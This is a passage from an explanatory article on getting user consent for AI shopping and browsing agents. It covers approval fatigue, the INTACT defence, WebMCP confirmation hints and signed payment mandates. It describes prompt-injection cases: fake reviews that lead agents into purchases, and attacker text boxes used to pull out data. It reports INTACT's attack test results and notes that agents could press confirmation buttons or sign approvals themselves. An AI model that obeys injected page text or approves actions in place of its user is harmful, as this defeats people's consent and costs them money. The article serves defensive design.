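A confirmation proves more than an ordinary click only if neither the agent nor the page can press the button. The browser or agent product therefore has to display it outside the page. A desktop agent can usually click buttons there too, so approving a consequential action may require a fingerprint, a touch on a security key or a second device.

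The request also has to describe one action in enough detail for the person to notice a mistake. For the ink order, "Allow Claude to continue?" is too vague, but "Pay $38 to this shop for one black cartridge, with no repeat delivery" would be enough. If the price or quantity changes afterwards, the approval should no longer count. Otherwise the agent could repeat the mistake from the ticket test, where the price rose after the agent had looked at it.

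Neither the agent nor the shop can be relied on to write that description accurately. An agent that has misread the page will describe the order it thinks it is placing, and a dishonest shop can call a subscription a "free trial". Members of the W3C community group that develops WebMCP discussed this problem in December 2025. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025), malicious sites could exploit a browser dialog that displays text they control. The safest details to show are those the browser can verify itself, such as the site's address, or those the shop has signed and can't later change.

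Finally, confirmations have to be rare enough for people to read them. Google's top subscription allows up to 200 auto browse tasks a day, and each begins with a plan for the user to review. If Chrome also required confirmation before every form submission, the user would have to approve each use of a site's search box by the agent.

### How people respond to repeated requests

The most direct evidence on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the requests, because most may have deserved approval. A better test would include requests that nobody should approve and count how many users noticed them.

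An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for newer users. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

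Supervision of this kind may suit programming better than shopping. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, and tests may reveal it within minutes, but someone who interrupts an agent just after it has pressed "Pay now" is too late to stop the order. These users were also working with a programming tool, and many were professionals, so people who delegate their shopping may behave differently.

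A hostile site could also tire people deliberately. In May 2026, members of the WebMCP group worried that an abusive page might keep demanding the user's attention. Legitimate software can add to the problem too. If both the shop and the agent ask the user to confirm the same order, the user will probably read the second request less carefully.

### INTACT: asking only about third-party content

Iqbal's INTACT, published in October 2026, tries to ask rarely by using what the browser can establish about each part of a page. It works in this order:

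1. **Record who made each element.** As the page loads, INTACT notes which script created or changed each element, and treats anything it can't trace as untrusted.
2. **Record what each element can do.** A link can open a page and a text box can accept typing. A plain paragraph can do neither.
3. **Plan one element at a time.** For each element, the model receives the user's request, that element's own markup and a log of the steps so far, but no other element's text. It decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, what to do with it.
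4. **Check the step.** Ordinary code, not the model, rejects any operation the element doesn't support.
5. **Ask about third parties.** Before acting on an element that a third party created or changed, INTACT asks the user.

Planning one element at a time would help against the false review that told buyers to add a protection plan. The model would read the review when deciding what to do with it, but would not see the review's text later, when deciding whether to tick the box for the protection plan.

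Iqbal tested the design on 1,091 real web pages, adding one attack to each. Some attacks were instructions to click something elsewhere on the page. Others added a text box controlled by the attacker, with instructions to copy information into it. To simulate an agent that an attack had already compromised, Iqbal instructed the model to follow injected commands. The figures therefore measure how well each design limits what a compromised model can do, not how often attacks compromise a model.

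A conventional planner that read the whole page at once followed 797 of the attacks (73.1%). With INTACT, 140 attacks (12.8%) produced a step in the plan, and none of those steps could run without the user's consent.

| Attack | Attempts | Got through INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Click something elsewhere on the page | 545 | 8 (1.5%) |
| Copy information into the attacker's own text box | 546 | 132 (24.2%) |

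The eight attacks in the first row would have achieved nothing even with consent, because the planner tried to click the attacker's note, which wasn't clickable. The other 132 are more troubling. In 101 of them, the planner proposed pressing the attacker's "Continue" button, which on its own looked like the next step of a form. The planner never copied the information the attacker wanted, although it once guessed the first word correctly.

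INTACT's protection against those 132 attacks depends on how people would answer its requests, which Iqbal didn't test. If people approved 93% of them, as Claude Code users did, about 123 of the 132 attacks would go ahead. People might be more suspicious of an unfamiliar advertiser than of a programming tool, but the prompt "Press Continue?" gives them little reason for suspicion.

INTACT does keep requests rare. On the same 1,091 tasks without attacks, it would have asked the user something on 112. Of those, 58 involved cookie dialogs and 32 involved services such as video players or calendars. The other 22 were false alarms about a site's own second domain, such as samsclubimages.com for Sam's Club. A person would have trouble answering those requests well, because a scammer could register a very similar name.

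Under the same rule, some important actions don't require the user's confirmation. If "Pay now" belongs to the shop itself, INTACT lets the agent press it without asking, because Iqbal trusts the site the user is visiting and leaves a separate layer to judge whether a request amounts to a purchase. INTACT would require confirmation before the agent enters a card number into a payment company's frame, but not before the shop charges a stored card. It also wouldn't protect someone from a fake Walmart store, since the scammers would be the first party.

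The security reduces how much work gets completed, but the measured loss is modest. On 40 tasks, or 3.7%, a judge found the conventional plan appropriate but not INTACT's. The judge was the same AI model that had written the plans, it reached no verdict on about a third of them, and nobody carried the plans out. The real loss could be larger. For example, INTACT's planner can't compare values in different elements, so it can't pick the cheapest of several cartridges.

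Median planning time also rose from 2.5 to 83.2 seconds per task. Iqbal estimates that making the model calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. The extra calls added about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each task.

### WebMCP: calling a function without clicking

A shop that supports WebMCP might offer agents a tool called reorder_ink:

1. The shop's script registers the tool with a description and a list of inputs, such as the type of cartridge and the quantity.
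2. The agent reads the description and calls the tool with "black" and 1.
3. The shop's function runs in the page and returns a result, such as an order number.

This could prevent some mistakes, because an agent that has to send the number 1 is less likely to buy a box of twelve. Google (2026) presents WebMCP as more reliable than clicking, where the agent has to interpret each step. But the agent has to trust the shop's description. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* reports that Apple's WebKit team objected to this and quoted the specification's statement that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior".

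When an agent calls reorder_ink, no button receives a click, so the shop has no click event whose isTrusted value it could check. It is less clear whether the call gives the page user activation. Under the Chromestatus proposal for Chrome's trial, a site needs no activation to register a tool, and running one requires an agent. Neither the proposal nor the minutes of the group's meetings on 5 March, 14 May, 11 June and 20 August 2026 cover whether running a tool activates the page.

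The HTML Standard's ordinary rule suggests that an agent's function call doesn't count as user activation, because it is not one of the five qualifying input events. In that case, a tool that tried to open a payment window would fail unless someone had recently clicked on the page. A browser could make an exception, as Chromium has for game controllers.

Granting activation for every tool call would be risky, because a site could register a tool, call it from its own script and open a popup that nobody had asked for. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that in March 2026 the group agreed that agents not built into the browser, including those a site puts in its own page, could list and run the page's tools. A browser could avoid the problem by granting activation only for calls from its built-in agent.

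### How WebMCP asks for the user

WebMCP tools made from forms normally leave the final click on "Submit" to the person, but tools written in JavaScript rely on hints from the site. Google (2026) advises sites to set consequentialHint on a tool that books travel or transfers money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first, and readOnlyHint on one that changes nothing. These hints help honest sites avoid unwanted orders, but a dishonest site can leave out consequentialHint or label a purchase as read-only. Google (2026) also advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly indicate otherwise, which still leaves the decision partly to the site.

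Even honest sites may find the hints hard to apply. In its May discussion, the group easily classed drafting an email as reversible and sending it as irreversible. A calendar invitation was harder to classify, because the user can delete the event but the guests may already have seen it.

A tool can also pause to ask the user a question. The draft specification provides a function for this, requestUserInteraction(), but one version had not yet defined its steps. Brandon Walderman explained in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) for 14 May that the page displays the question and collects the answer, and the agent need not know about it. An agent that clicks within the page might therefore be able to press "Confirm" itself. At that meeting, Mozilla's Benjamin VanderSloot wanted a guarantee that the user would always see the question.

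In June the group considered a replacement, requestUserInput(), with three modes. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) for 11 June, the differences lie mainly in who handles the question:

- **Interactive:** the page asks the user directly.
- **Form:** the agent's product displays a form and passes the answers back to the tool.
- **URL:** the user opens a separate address, so that a password, for example, never passes through the agent.

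The group agreed to specify the interactive mode first and continue discussing the others. Form and URL modes matter most when the agent runs on a remote server, because its user may be on a phone and unable to see the page. Dominic Farolino noted that the browser can't always detect that an agent is controlling it, so it may not pass a question on when it should.

The specification could also require agents to get consent before certain actions. Johann Hofmann suggested this at the December 2025 meeting, but doubted that a web standard would ever specify what the request looks like. Walderman warned that an extension might skip the consent checks.

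These questions were still open in late 2026. By 20 August, neither the W3C's Technical Architecture Group nor its privacy reviewers had reached a conclusion, and the security groups had only a draft threat model, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) for that day. Chrome's trial is due to run until version 156, and a full release is planned for version 157.

### Payment instructions the user signs

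If an agent's product asks its user on screen to confirm the ink order, the shop receives only the order and has to trust that somebody approved it. A digital signature can carry the approval to the shop in a form the shop can check.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its signed records are called mandates, and what the user signs depends on whether they are present when the agent pays.

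If the user is present, the agent fills the basket and the shop signs its contents and price. The user reviews the basket on their own device and approves it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the device signs the approval. AP2 calls the record of the agreed basket a cart mandate. The shop can verify that the user's key signed the approval for exactly the basket the shop offered. If anyone, including the agent, later changes one cartridge to twelve, the signatures no longer match.

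If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate before the agent starts shopping. The mandate describes what they want and can set limits, such as which shops the agent may use and when the permission expires. The shop can check that the signature is valid and that the order fits the limits. If the shop isn't sure an item matches the description, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

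An intent mandate, like any delegated intention, can be satisfied by something the user didn't want. A user might sign for "one black cartridge, up to $40, by Friday", and the agent might buy a cartridge that doesn't fit their printer. The order would satisfy every limit the shop can check. Still, if an injection added a $60 protection plan, the order would exceed the signed limit, and the shop or the payment company could detect that without guessing what the user had meant.

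A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The bank can then apply stricter fraud checks when the user was absent, which it can't do with an ordinary card payment.

In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, the agent's operator signs each request with a key that Visa has listed for approved agents. The signature covers the shop's address, the particular page, the time, an expiry and a random value that prevents reuse. It also indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying.

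| Record | Who signs | When | What the shop can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 cart mandate | The shop, then the user | At checkout | The user's key approved this basket at this price |
| AP2 intent mandate | The user | Before the agent shops | The order is within limits the user signed |
| Visa's signed request | The agent's operator | With each request | An approved agent recently sent this request to this page |

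Visa's protocol helps shops admit real shopping agents and keep out other automated programs. Requests can also carry details that help the shop recognise the customer. But if instructions injected into a review lead an approved agent to add a protection plan, the operator's signature on that request is still valid.

AP2's signatures are only as reliable as the control over the user's key. If a desktop agent can approve a mandate by clicking in a software wallet, the shop receives a valid signature for a basket no person has seen. A key that requires user verification, such as a fingerprint, prevents the agent from approving the mandate alone, but the person may still touch the sensor without reading the basket.
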